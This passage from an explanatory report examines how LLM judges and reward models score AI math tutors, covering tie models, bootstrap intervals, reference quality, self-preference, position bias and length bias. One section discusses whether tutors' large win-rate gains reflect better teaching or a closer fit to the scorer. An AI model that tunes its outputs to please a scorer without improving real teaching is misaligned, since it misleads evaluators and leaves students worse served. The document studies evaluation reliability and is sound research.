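However, if each tutor has been compared only with the reference, the model adds an assumption but no evidence. It ranks the tutors in the same order as their win rates, and its predictions about direct comparisons remain untested. For tutors A and B above, it would predict that A beats B 69% of the time, but B would actually win 80%.

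The remedy is to compare the tutors with each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair when there are three or fewer models, because three models make only three pairs, the same number of comparisons as judging each model against an outside reference. Xu and colleagues compared all 20 of their assistants in pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. After adjustment for length, the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.950 to 0.964. This small gain required many more comparisons.

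Even when the judge compares tutors directly, the scoring model has to place them all on a single scale. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that this can distort a ranking when the judge's preferences are circular, such as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The basic model also has no place for ties. One solution is to enter each tie as half a win for both sides. Another is an extension that Davidson published in 1970, which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out as follows:

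P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

P(*i* and *j* tie) = ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*) / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

The extra number, ν, represents how readily the judge declares a tie. When it is zero, the formula reduces to the basic model.

The tutor with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses fits these equations exactly if its strength is 2, the reference's is 1 and ν is √2. The denominator is then 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The ratio of the strengths equals the ratio of wins to losses, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces to Davidson's starting assumption. For a single pair, the strengths are therefore the same as if the evaluator had dropped the ties. But the model still uses the ties to estimate ν, which it needs to predict how often other pairs will tie. A tutor with a strength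 of 8 would beat the same reference 62% of the time and tie with it 31% of the time, because ties become rarer as the gap in strength widens.

A single value of ν for every pair may be too simple. Ameli and colleagues fitted the model to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and the model's errors on ties exceeded 10%. The fit improved greatly when they let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair.

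### How certain is the score?

A win rate of 60% from 100 dialogues is only an estimate, and another 100 dialogues would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how large that variation is likely to be. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which treats the dialogues in the sample as a stand-in for all the dialogues that the evaluator might have used:

1. Keep all the verdicts from each dialogue together.
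2. Draw 100 dialogues at random from the original 100, returning each one after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the score from the dialogues drawn.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores.

For 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, counting each tie as half a win, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The procedure works equally well for a composite score, as long as the third step repeats the whole calculation. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing conversational models, does this by resampling whole dialogues 1,000 times.

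It would be a mistake to draw individual verdicts instead. A hundred dialogues with seven criteria each yield 700 verdicts, but because the criteria overlap, verdicts on the same response tend to go together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of verdicts per dialogue and ρ is the correlation between them. With seven verdicts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4, so 700 verdicts carry about as much information as 175 independent ones. An interval that ignored the correlation would be half as wide as it should be. Resampling whole dialogues corrects for this automatically because each resample preserves the dependence within a conversation, as *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) explains. If a benchmark tests several turns from one dialogue, those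 turns should also be resampled together.

The difference may be modest in practice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, groups its 1,200 comparisons into 200 sets of six that share the same proposals. Resampling whole sets widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

To compare two tutors, an evaluator should calculate both scores from the same dialogues in each resample, then take the difference. Some dialogues are harder than others, so using different dialogues could give one tutor an easier set by chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses this method with 10,000 resamples to compare models on a different task.

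Detecting a small difference between two models takes many prompts. Suppose one model does better than the other on 55% of the prompts where they get different verdicts against the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that an evaluator needs 617 of these prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because many other prompts give both models the same verdict, the evaluator needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total, depending on the reference.

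Shi and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, but they can be roughly estimated for the overall verdict. With about 4,600 independent dialogues, each leading model's win rate has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so Claude's 2.5-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to be luck. DeepSeek-V3's lead of 0.6 on the composite is much less certain, and checking it would require the individual verdicts. The Modelling scores are even less certain, since they probably rest on between 220 and 440 responses.

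An interval can be narrow even when the judge is biased, because a judge that favours a certain kind of response will do so in every resample. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn that more data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong". They simulated comparisons by several judges of unequal reliability and fitted a standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike. As the number of comparisons grew, the 95% intervals shrank around biased estimates and contained the true scores less often.

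## Does it matter who wrote the reference response?

A mediocre tutor can look good when compared with weak references, so it helps to know who wrote them. Authorship can also affect the judge directly, because a language model may favour text that resembles its own writing or that its prompt describes as expert work.

### Machine-written and human references

Language models wrote most of the content used in KMP-Dialogue's references. Shi and colleagues took existing school mathematics problems and replaced their solutions with model-written ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash then generated most of the teaching material, including follow-up questions, corrections of mistakes, practice problems and answers to confused students. The dialogue plans arranged this material into lessons.

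Five PhD students in computer science checked the 5,910 plans. Each student spent about 20 hours on this, which works out to roughly a minute per plan if each plan had one reader. They looked for material the model had invented and for steps in an illogical order, and they rejected 451 plans (7.6%). They did this before a model wrote the dialogues, so they could not catch mistakes in the final wording, such as the reference that treats 499 as a number of the form A74.

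Macina and colleagues' MathTutorBench uses human teachers' responses from two datasets, MathDial and Bridge. In MathDial, teachers tutored simulated students. Bridge, which Wang and colleagues used to study teachers' decisions, contains 700 excerpts from real online lessons, each with a novice tutor's response and an expert's revision of it. "A human teacher's response" to the same student turn can therefore mean either the novice's or the expert's, and the novice's should be much easier for an AI tutor to beat.

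MathDial's teachers were paid online participants who typed without a spelling checker and knew the student was a program. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, suggest that these conditions may have kept the teachers from doing their best. An AI tutor that outperforms their responses would not necessarily outperform the same people teaching a child in person.

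### What a weak reference does to the scores

Suppose tutor A has a strength of 4 in the Bradley–Terry model and tutor B has a strength of 6, so that B would win 60% of direct comparisons between them. Their win rates depend heavily on the strength of the reference:

| Strength of reference | A's win rate | B's win rate | Gap in points | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.4% | 54.5% | 10.1 | about 380 |
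| 1 | 80.0% | 85.7% | 5.7 | about 680 |
| 0.2 | 95.2% | 96.8% | 1.5 | about 2,550 |

The last column gives the number of dialogues per tutor needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming the two tutors' verdicts are independent. With the weakest reference, both tutors look excellent, and telling them apart takes almost seven times as many dialogues as with the strongest.

KMP-Dialogue's references appear fairly weak. On the overall verdict, 13 of the 19 models beat them more than half the time, including two with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Still, the scores range from 16.1% to 87.1%, so the references separate most of the models reasonably well. Stronger references would separate the leaders better, but the weakest tutors would all score close to zero.

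### Win rates against human teachers

MathTutorBench compares the tutor's response with the teacher's using a reward model instead of a prompted LLM judge. The researchers trained the reward model to score questions and hints higher than responses that give away part of the solution. In the standard scaffolding task, the tutor responds to a student's mistake after a short conversation. The hard version uses longer conversations. In both, the tutor receives a short prompt to respond as an experienced mathematics teacher, in a useful and caring way.

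In the 2025 results, LearnLM 1.5 Pro and the small model Llama 3.2 3B did best on the standard task, each beating the teachers 64% of the time. GPT-4o beat them 50% of the time, and a model specialised for mathematics 6%. On the hard task, LearnLM beat them 66% of the time, and no other model reached 50%.

Scores have since risen sharply for some models. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open models on about 70,000 examples, most of them educational, and compared them with leading commercial models. The table also gives results on the standard task with a longer prompt, which includes instructions to nudge students, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them. The last column shows scores on TutorBench, a separate test that uses expert-written rubrics to mark tutoring. All figures are percentages.

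| Model | Scaffolding | Scaffolding, hard | Scaffolding, longer prompt | TutorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (untrained base) | 20.4 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 45.5 |
| OmniEdu-4B | 75.8 | 84.8 | 76.5 | 46.7 |
| OmniEdu-27B | 78.7 | 83.6 | 79.8 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.9 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 69.5 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.5 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 | 46.3 |

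OmniEdu-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, beats the human teachers about 76% of the time on the standard task and 85% on the hard one. On the hard task, it scores about the same as Claude Opus 5 and the larger OmniEdu model. However, the commercial models seem to have been tested on far fewer cases. Claude's 84.31% is what 43 wins out of 51 would give, and GPT-5.4's 1.96% is 1 out of 51, while OmniEdu-4B's 84.77% fits 217 out of 256. With 51 cases, Claude's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so the hard task can't show whether Claude or OmniEdu-4B is better.

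### Better teaching or a closer fit to the scorer?

The rest of the table makes it hard to conclude from these numbers that a small model now teaches better than the teachers. Kimi K3 has the highest TutorBench score, but it loses to the teachers 80% of the time on the standard scaffolding task. With the longer prompt, it wins 69.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate also rises with the longer prompt, from 10.5% to 60.0%, and GPT-4o's rose from 50% to 82% in 2025. These models could evidently produce the kind of response that the scorer rewards, but they did so much less often without being told to. Their low scores probably reflect a habit of explaining the solution, which is what most people want from a general assistant.

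Training can change that habit permanently. OmniEdu-4B's win rate on the standard task is 55 points higher than its base model's, but its TutorBench score is only about one point higher. On the text-only part of TutorBench, its score for giving hints rose from 48.5% to 54.2%, while its score for adapting explanations to the student fell from 55.4% to 49.8%. These changes are consistent with the model having mainly learned to hint instead of explain.

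The training data include sets named after MathTutor and Bridge. Liang and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the tests, so the model should not have seen the answers, but it could still have learned their style. There is also some evidence that the model improved more broadly. On LongTutor, which tests whether a tutor can use a student's learning history, OmniEdu-4B's teaching score rose from 1.60 to 2.29, although the training data also include LongTutor material.

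A different training method gives the tutor less opportunity to learn what the scorer rates highly. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter tutor when its simulated students did better on a test after the lesson. The tutor's win rate against the human teachers rose from 33.1% to 72.0% on the standard task, and from 32.4% to 67.3% on the hard one. The researchers did not use MathTutorBench's scorer in training, but they blocked any message to the student that revealed the final answer, which would have encouraged some of the behaviour that the scorer rates highly.

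The win rates also rose without a matching improvement in the simulated students' results. The main version of Sherpa trained with students who wanted particular kinds of help, such as a comparison of two methods, and rejected anything else. It raised students' average accuracy from 48.6% to 69.0%. Another version, trained only with students who had no such preferences, raised it to just 52.0% but still won 65.3% of its comparisons with the human teachers. Adapting to a student over several turns made a large difference to the simulated students' results, but most of that difference didn't show up when single responses were compared.

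In a separate study, 96 high-school teachers compared Sherpa's responses with those of the model it was trained from, and chose Sherpa's in 79.6% of the judgements that were not ties. But the students in these conversations had explicitly asked for a certain kind of help, and the study compared Sherpa only with another AI tutor, so we don't know whether the teachers would have preferred its responses to a colleague's.

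The safest conclusion is that these models' responses fit one definition of scaffolding better than the teachers' typed responses do. Some of this difference is probably a real improvement, since asking useful questions is part of good teaching. Finding out how much requires showing the human and AI responses to people.

### The blind study of human and AI tutors

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues compared tutors using 210 pairs of conversations, each cut to its first five turns. One conversation in each pair came from MathDial, the source of many of MathTutorBench's references. In the other, a GPT-4-based tutoring program called MWPTutor taught the same problem to the same kind of simulated student. The researchers recruited 35 people who reported teaching experience, and five of them judged each pair without knowing that any of the participants were machines. They chose the better tutor on engagement,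 empathy, scaffolding and conciseness, or rated the two equal.

The researchers scored each pair by adding one point for every vote for the AI tutor and subtracting one for every vote for the human, so scores ran from −5 to 5. The averages were 0.65 for empathy, 0.55 for scaffolding, 0.55 for conciseness and 0.25 for engagement. If no one declared a tie, an average of 0.55 means that about 56% of the votes went to the AI tutor. The difference on engagement could be due to chance.

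Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B) compared the same pairs and overwhelmingly favoured the AI tutor on all four measures. Their scores correlated only weakly with the educators', so they were not just a stronger version of the educators' preferences. Relying on these judges would have produced the same winner but greatly exaggerated the margin.

A reference response is not necessarily a good example of scaffolding just because its author intended it to be one. MathDial's teachers labelled the purpose of each of their turns as they wrote it. The educators favoured the AI tutor on scaffolding by an average of 0.18 when one of the teacher's turns in the excerpt was meant as scaffolding, and by 1.28 when three were. The researchers are unsure why the gap was larger.

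Some of the AI tutor's advantage may have had little to do with teaching. The human responses contained typos, missing capitals and grammatical mistakes, which the researchers think may have made them seem less engaging. Some of the human tutors' advantages may also have had little to do with teaching. The educators could not see the student's original solution, and when the AI tutor ignored it and started the problem over, they rated the human tutor as more engaging.

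### Self-preference

One possible reason for the LLM judges' enthusiasm is self-preference, since the AI tutor's writing resembles their own. This bias is difficult to measure because a model that prefers its own responses may be right. If GPT-4o chooses its own response in 70% of comparisons, that could be bias, or its responses could be better 70% of the time. The usual solution is to have people judge the same pairs:

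self-preference = judge's win rate for its own text − people's win rate for that text

If people choose GPT-4o's response in 60% of those comparisons, the estimate is 10 points. Zheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their early study of LLM judges. GPT-4's win rate was about 10 points higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude v1's was about 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to say whether self-preference caused the differences.

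There are two main explanations for why it might happen. One is that a model recognises its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also came to prefer them more. The other explanation, which Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2025, is that judges favour familiar wording whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which describes how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* words or word pieces,

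perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ*))

where *p*(*wᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the ones before it. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because it tends to choose words that it considers likely. A teacher's hurried message with two typos would have a high one.

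Recent evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could explain why judges prefer answers in English to those in other languages. Lower perplexity, which indicates more familiar text, had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the judge's preference, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured the English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese. The judge had not written the answers, so this is only indirect evidence about self-preference.

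Recognition can't fully explain the blind study's results. GPT-4o might have recognised the style of a tutor built on GPT-4, but the Qwen and Llama judges came from other companies and behaved much like GPT-4o. A shared preference for the tidy prose that language models write seems more likely. If so, using another company's model as the judge would not remove the bias, and human-written references would be at a disadvantage with almost any LLM judge.

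KMP-Dialogue may have the opposite bias. Its judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also generated most of the material behind the references. If it rates its own style more highly, it may favour the references and give most tutors a lower win rate than they deserve. The effect would be weaker if another model wrote the final dialogues, but some wording from the original practice problems or explanations could remain. Shi and colleagues did not test for this.

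When Gemini 2.0 Flash is tested as a tutor, its response and the reference may both resemble the judge's writing, so any self-preference should roughly cancel out, while other companies' tutors would still be at a disadvantage. Yet Gemini came twelfth of the 19 models on the overall verdict, behind a model with 7 billion parameters. Self-preference was evidently not strong enough to lift Gemini above better tutors, though it might still have lowered their scores by a few points.

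The researchers could test this directly with fairly little work. They could have a model from another company rewrite the references without changing the teaching, then run the comparisons again with the same judge. If the tutors' win rates rose, the original wording had been helping the references win.

### Telling the judge which response is the expert's

The expert label in the judge's prompt could also favour KMP-Dialogue's references. A judge could reasonably treat the label as evidence of quality, much as a person would trust a textbook's solution more than a stranger's. But the label can bias the judge towards the reference before it has read either response, which is most likely to matter when the two are close in quality or hard to check.

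Labels can affect automatic scores, as the "teacher:" label did in the BEA competition. But the model that produced those scores was much simpler than today's judges, which may be harder to influence.

For KMP-Dialogue, the best available evidence comes from a human check on 300 test cases covering three tutors. The human raters saw the pairs without labels and had no reason to favour Gemini's style, so a judge that strongly favoured the reference for either reason should have given the tutors much lower scores than the raters did. These are the composite scores from both:

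| Tutor | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.1 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 61.1 | 60.2 |

The judge was slightly harsher than the human raters on Claude and DeepSeek, and slightly more lenient on LearnLM. The judge and LearnLM are both Google models, so self-preference would produce this pattern, but so could chance in a sample of this size. A large bias towards the reference looks unlikely for these three tutors. However, the raters were computer science students, so they may have missed some of the same weaknesses in the references as the judge.

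The check also can't separate the effect of the label from that of the writing style. To isolate the label's effect, an evaluator could have the judge compare the same pairs three times: with no label, with the expert label on the reference, and with the expert label on the tutor response. Some verdicts change even when the judge repeats the same comparison, so only changes beyond that number would be due to the label.

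## Does the order of the two responses change the verdict?

The order of the two responses alone can decide the verdict, even when nothing in the prompt hints at who wrote which. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose the first as more detailed and wider in range. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 chose the other answer, which now came first, for almost the same reasons.

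A judge has position bias when the order of the two responses changes its verdict. The usual way to detect this is an order swap, in which the judge compares the same pair twice, once in each order.

An invented example shows how much order can matter. A judge compares a tutor's responses with reference responses on 100 student turns. The tutor's response is better in 40 of them, worse in 30 and equally good in 30. The judge picks the better response in all 70 unequal pairs, whichever response comes first. It never declares a tie, and in the 30 equal pairs it picks the first response 24 times (80%).

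If the tutor always comes first, it wins 40 + 24 = 64 comparisons. If it always comes second, it wins 40 + 6 = 46. A judge that split the level pairs evenly would give it 55. The same tutor can therefore look clearly better or slightly worse than the reference, depending on an order the evaluator may not have thought about.

### Two measures of position bias

The first measure is position consistency, the share of pairs whose verdict stays the same when the order is swapped. The second is the net preference for first or second place. One way to calculate it is to take the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response shown first both times, and subtract the share in which it picks the response shown second both times.

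An evaluator needs to measure both net preference and consistency, because judges with the same net preference can differ in consistency. Of the 30 level pairs in the example, the judge might pick whichever response comes first in 18, the tutor's response in both orders in 6, and the reference in both orders in 6. Or it might pick the first response in 24 and the second in 6. In both cases, the tutor wins 64% of the time when its response comes first and 46% when it comes second, so the net preference is 18 points. But consistency is 82% in the first case and 70% in the second.

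A judge can have no net preference for either position and still reverse many verdicts when the responses are swapped, if the reversals in each direction cancel out. The win rate would then be about right, but a developer couldn't rely on the verdict for a particular student's turn.

Some reversals are random. To check for this, Shi, Ma and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2024; not the group that built KMP-Bench) had 15 judges repeat comparisons in the same order as well as with the order swapped. The capable judges mostly repeated their verdicts when the order stayed the same, so chance could not explain their position bias.

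### Why close pairs are affected most

When one response is much better, its quality usually outweighs any advantage of position. When the two are nearly equal, there is little else to decide the verdict. The Bradley–Terry model can express this with one extra number, γ, for the advantage of coming first:

P(*i* beats *j* when *i* comes first) = γπ*ᵢ* / (γπ*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

If γ is 1, order has no effect. If γ is 2, a tutor as good as the reference wins 67% of comparisons when its response comes first and 33% when it comes second. A tutor with 20 times the reference's strength wins 98% when first and 91% when second. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting judges' position bias, builds on models of this kind, which date from the 1970s.

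Zheng and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of other models. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent on 98.8% of pairs when the other model was LLaMA-13B, which was much weaker than GPT-3.5, but on only 67.5% when it was Claude-v1, which was about as good as GPT-3.5.

Shi, Ma and colleagues also found that the quality gap between the two responses strongly affected how often their order changed the verdict, while the length of the text had very little effect. However, they estimated the gap from the judges' own win rates, counting each reversal as half a win for both sides. If a judge reversed every verdict, every gap would be zero, so part of the relationship comes from how they measured the gap.

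### Early findings

In the first large test, in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of similar answers. They then gave each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

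The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Part of Claude's inconsistency came from the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it began to favour the second answer. They suspected that position bias came from the training data or from these models reading text from left to right, but they tested neither idea.

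Judges differ in which position they favour. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tends to favour the first response and ChatGPT the second, although GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, favoured the first in the test above. More recent results for one small model, GPT-4o-mini, also conflict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first response most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its choice depended on the order for 329 pairs, and it picked whichever summary came second in 273 of them. An evaluator therefore can't take a judge's bias from one study and subtract it from the results of another.

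### The 2026 study of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench (where one response is objectively correct) and 2,981 from RewardBench (where people had already chosen the better response).

They measured net position bias on MT-Bench, as the distance between the first response's share of wins and one half. For 17 of the judges, they also ran the MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times in both orders. This gave them a reversal rate, which is the share of verdicts that changed with the order, and a measure of how well each judge agreed with itself when nothing changed (1 is perfect). These are the results for nine judges:

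| Judge | Company | Net position bias | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
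| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Anthropic's four judges had low net bias, between 0.004 and 0.041. OpenAI's seven ranged from 0.013 to 0.083, with GPT-5.4 the highest. Google's three varied most, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the company that made a judge doesn't reliably predict its bias. A low net bias can also hide many reversals. MiniMax M2.7's was only 0.020, but it changed 18% of its verdicts. Those reversals must have largely cancelled out, and some were probably noise, because the model agreed with itself less than most of the other judges did.

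The net bias figures are hard to convert into points on a win rate because they don't show which position the judge preferred, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted ties. If a tie counted as half a win for each side, the net bias could be at most half the reversal rate, but Qwen's net bias of 0.192 is slightly more than its whole reversal rate of 18.9%. Ties, or some other difference in the counting, must have inflated it. Still, Qwen also had the highest reversal rate on MT-Bench, so order almost certainly affected it badly.

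The study also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that had it, to keep the judges comparable. Some of them might do better with full reasoning.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study when the same comparison was repeated. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, but it has a simple explanation. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict every time it repeated a comparison, regardless of the quality of the responses. An evaluator who only reruns the same prompt might therefore conclude that Qwen was one of the best judges.

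A verdict that stays the same when the responses are swapped is better evidence, but it can still be wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer response would choose the same one in either order. Zheng and colleagues found the early judges much more consistent on mathematics and coding questions (86%) than on the humanities (36%), even though their verdicts on mathematics were often wrong. A judge of mathematics tutoring could likewise make the same mistake in both orders.

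### Order in tutoring benchmarks

KMP-Dialogue always puts the tutor response first, and Shi and colleagues do not report repeating the comparisons with the order reversed. Their prompt contains no warning about order. It also discourages ties, which pushes the judge to pick a winner in close pairs, where order matters most. So the scores may contain some position bias, but its size and direction are unknown.

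Results for related judges suggest this is worth checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to KMP-Dialogue's judge, reversed 12% to 22% of its verdicts in the 2026 study. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a smaller version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs.

Verdicts on separate criteria may be even less stable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges compared pairs on six criteria, and on average 31.4% of their verdicts changed when the two responses were swapped. The order of the criteria can also bias a judge, according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), and swapping the responses would not correct this bias.

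No calculation can remove the effect from KMP-Dialogue's published scores. If the tutor's response always comes first, the scores depend only on γ multiplied by the tutor's strength, and the two can't be separated. If the real judge favoured the first response as strongly as in the invented example, where γ is about 1.44, correcting for the bias would lower Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall win rate as a tutor from 58.5% to about 49%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 87.1% to about 82%. If it favoured the second response equally strongly, the correction would raise them to about 67% and 91%. The ranking of the tutors would stay the same in both cases, because γ multiplies every tutor's strength equally, so the claim that one tutor beats another is more secure than the claim that a tutor beats the reference.

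The human check on KMP-Dialogue's judge is some evidence against a strong order effect, because the judge's scores were close to the raters'. A strong preference for the first response should have made the judge noticeably more generous than the raters. But the expert label on the reference could have biased the judge toward the reference and hidden that preference. The three tutors in the check were also fairly strong, and order probably matters more for tutors that win about half the time.

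In MathTutorBench, Macina and colleagues randomised the order of the responses when they tested LLM judges, because they knew about position bias. Order can't affect the benchmark's published win rates, because its reward model scores each response separately.

### Random order or both orders?

An evaluator can deal with position bias by randomising the order or by judging every pair twice. If the judge makes both comparisons, a reversal can count as a tie, or the evaluator can average the two results. Here is what each method does with the invented judge, assuming the version that reverses 18 verdicts:

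| Method | Judgements per pair | Result for the tutor | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | About 55%, depending on the shuffle | Which verdicts depended on order |
| Both orders, reversals as ties | 2 | 46 wins, 18 ties, 36 losses | Which ties were reversals |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 55% | Whether the judge was consistent |

Random order removes the bias only on average. In this example, 18 verdicts depend on the shuffle, and about 97% of shuffles would give a win rate between 51% and 59%. With 4,600 dialogues, the shuffle would rarely put the same judge's win rate off by more than 0.6 points, so randomising is a sensible choice for a large benchmark. Every tutor should get the same order on the same dialogue, so that none benefits from a luckier shuffle.

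Counting reversals as ties is the more cautious rule, and Zheng and colleagues used it in their main experiments. It avoids declaring a winner on weak evidence, but it creates more ties, so the win rate depends more on how the evaluator scores them. Here the tutor's win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win and 46% if it counts as nothing.

Averaging gives the same 55% as counting ties as half a win if the judge itself never declares a tie. If the judge picks the tutor in one order and declares a tie in the other, averaging gives the tutor three quarters of a win, while the cautious rule gives it half. Averaging therefore keeps a little more information about close pairs.

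Neither rule makes the judge better at telling good teaching from bad. A judge that always picked the first response would give every tutor exactly 50% after averaging, which would remove the bias but also hide any difference between the tutors.

Counting reversals as ties can lower a judge's measured accuracy. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, found that it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on adversarial pairs, in which one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B also lost accuracy. A tie is always wrong on such pairs. A judge that reverses its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so judging each pair once in a random order gets about half of the reversed pairs right, while the tie rule gets none. We would expect an 11-point fall if GPT-4o reversed about 22% of its verdicts.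 Averaging would have given half credit for each reversal and avoided most of the loss.

If judging every pair twice costs too much, the evaluator can randomise the order of the responses in each pair and judge only a sample in both orders. If the true reversal rate were 18%, a sample of 300 pairs would estimate it to within about four percentage points. For KMP-Dialogue, that would mean 300 extra judgements for each tutor instead of about 4,600.

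## Do judges favour longer responses?

Swapping the order of the responses does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones, and this preference can distort a ranking more than position bias does. If every tutor's response is shown first, a preference for the first response helps all the tutors, but a preference for length mostly helps those that write more. Chatbots differ widely in how much they write. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that needed only a very short reply, such as a question about a capital city. The typical amount of unnecessary text differed by a factor of about ten between models.

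However, a judge that picks the longer response may have a good reason. Suppose a tutor tells the student who wrote 50 for 5 × 6 that 5 × 10 is 50, so 5 × 6 must be something else. Any of these additions would make the response longer:

- general encouragement, such as a reminder that multiplication takes practice;
- a further hint, such as a suggestion to count up in fives;
- the answer, 30.

A judge that prefers the version with the encouragement probably has verbosity bias, since the extra text adds nothing the student can use to solve the problem. A judge that prefers the version with the hint may be right, especially if the student is stuck. A judge that prefers the version with the answer is rewarding completeness, which is usually good in a general assistant but in a tutor means leaking the answer.

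### Padding and truncation

Soumik's study of bias correction used two tests to separate the effect of length from that of completeness. One of them, the padding test, has 50 pairs of answers to general questions. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that elaborated on it without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer, minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. If the judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.44 means that the judge prefers the longer answer in 72% of pairs.

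The truncation test has 25 pairs. Each consists of a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off at the end of a sentence about 40% of the way through. The full answer is more complete, so the judge should prefer it.

Soumik ran both tests between April and June 2025, using a plain prompt and several more elaborate ones:

| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Padding, reasoning with rubric and order swap | Truncation, plain prompt |
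|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% correct |
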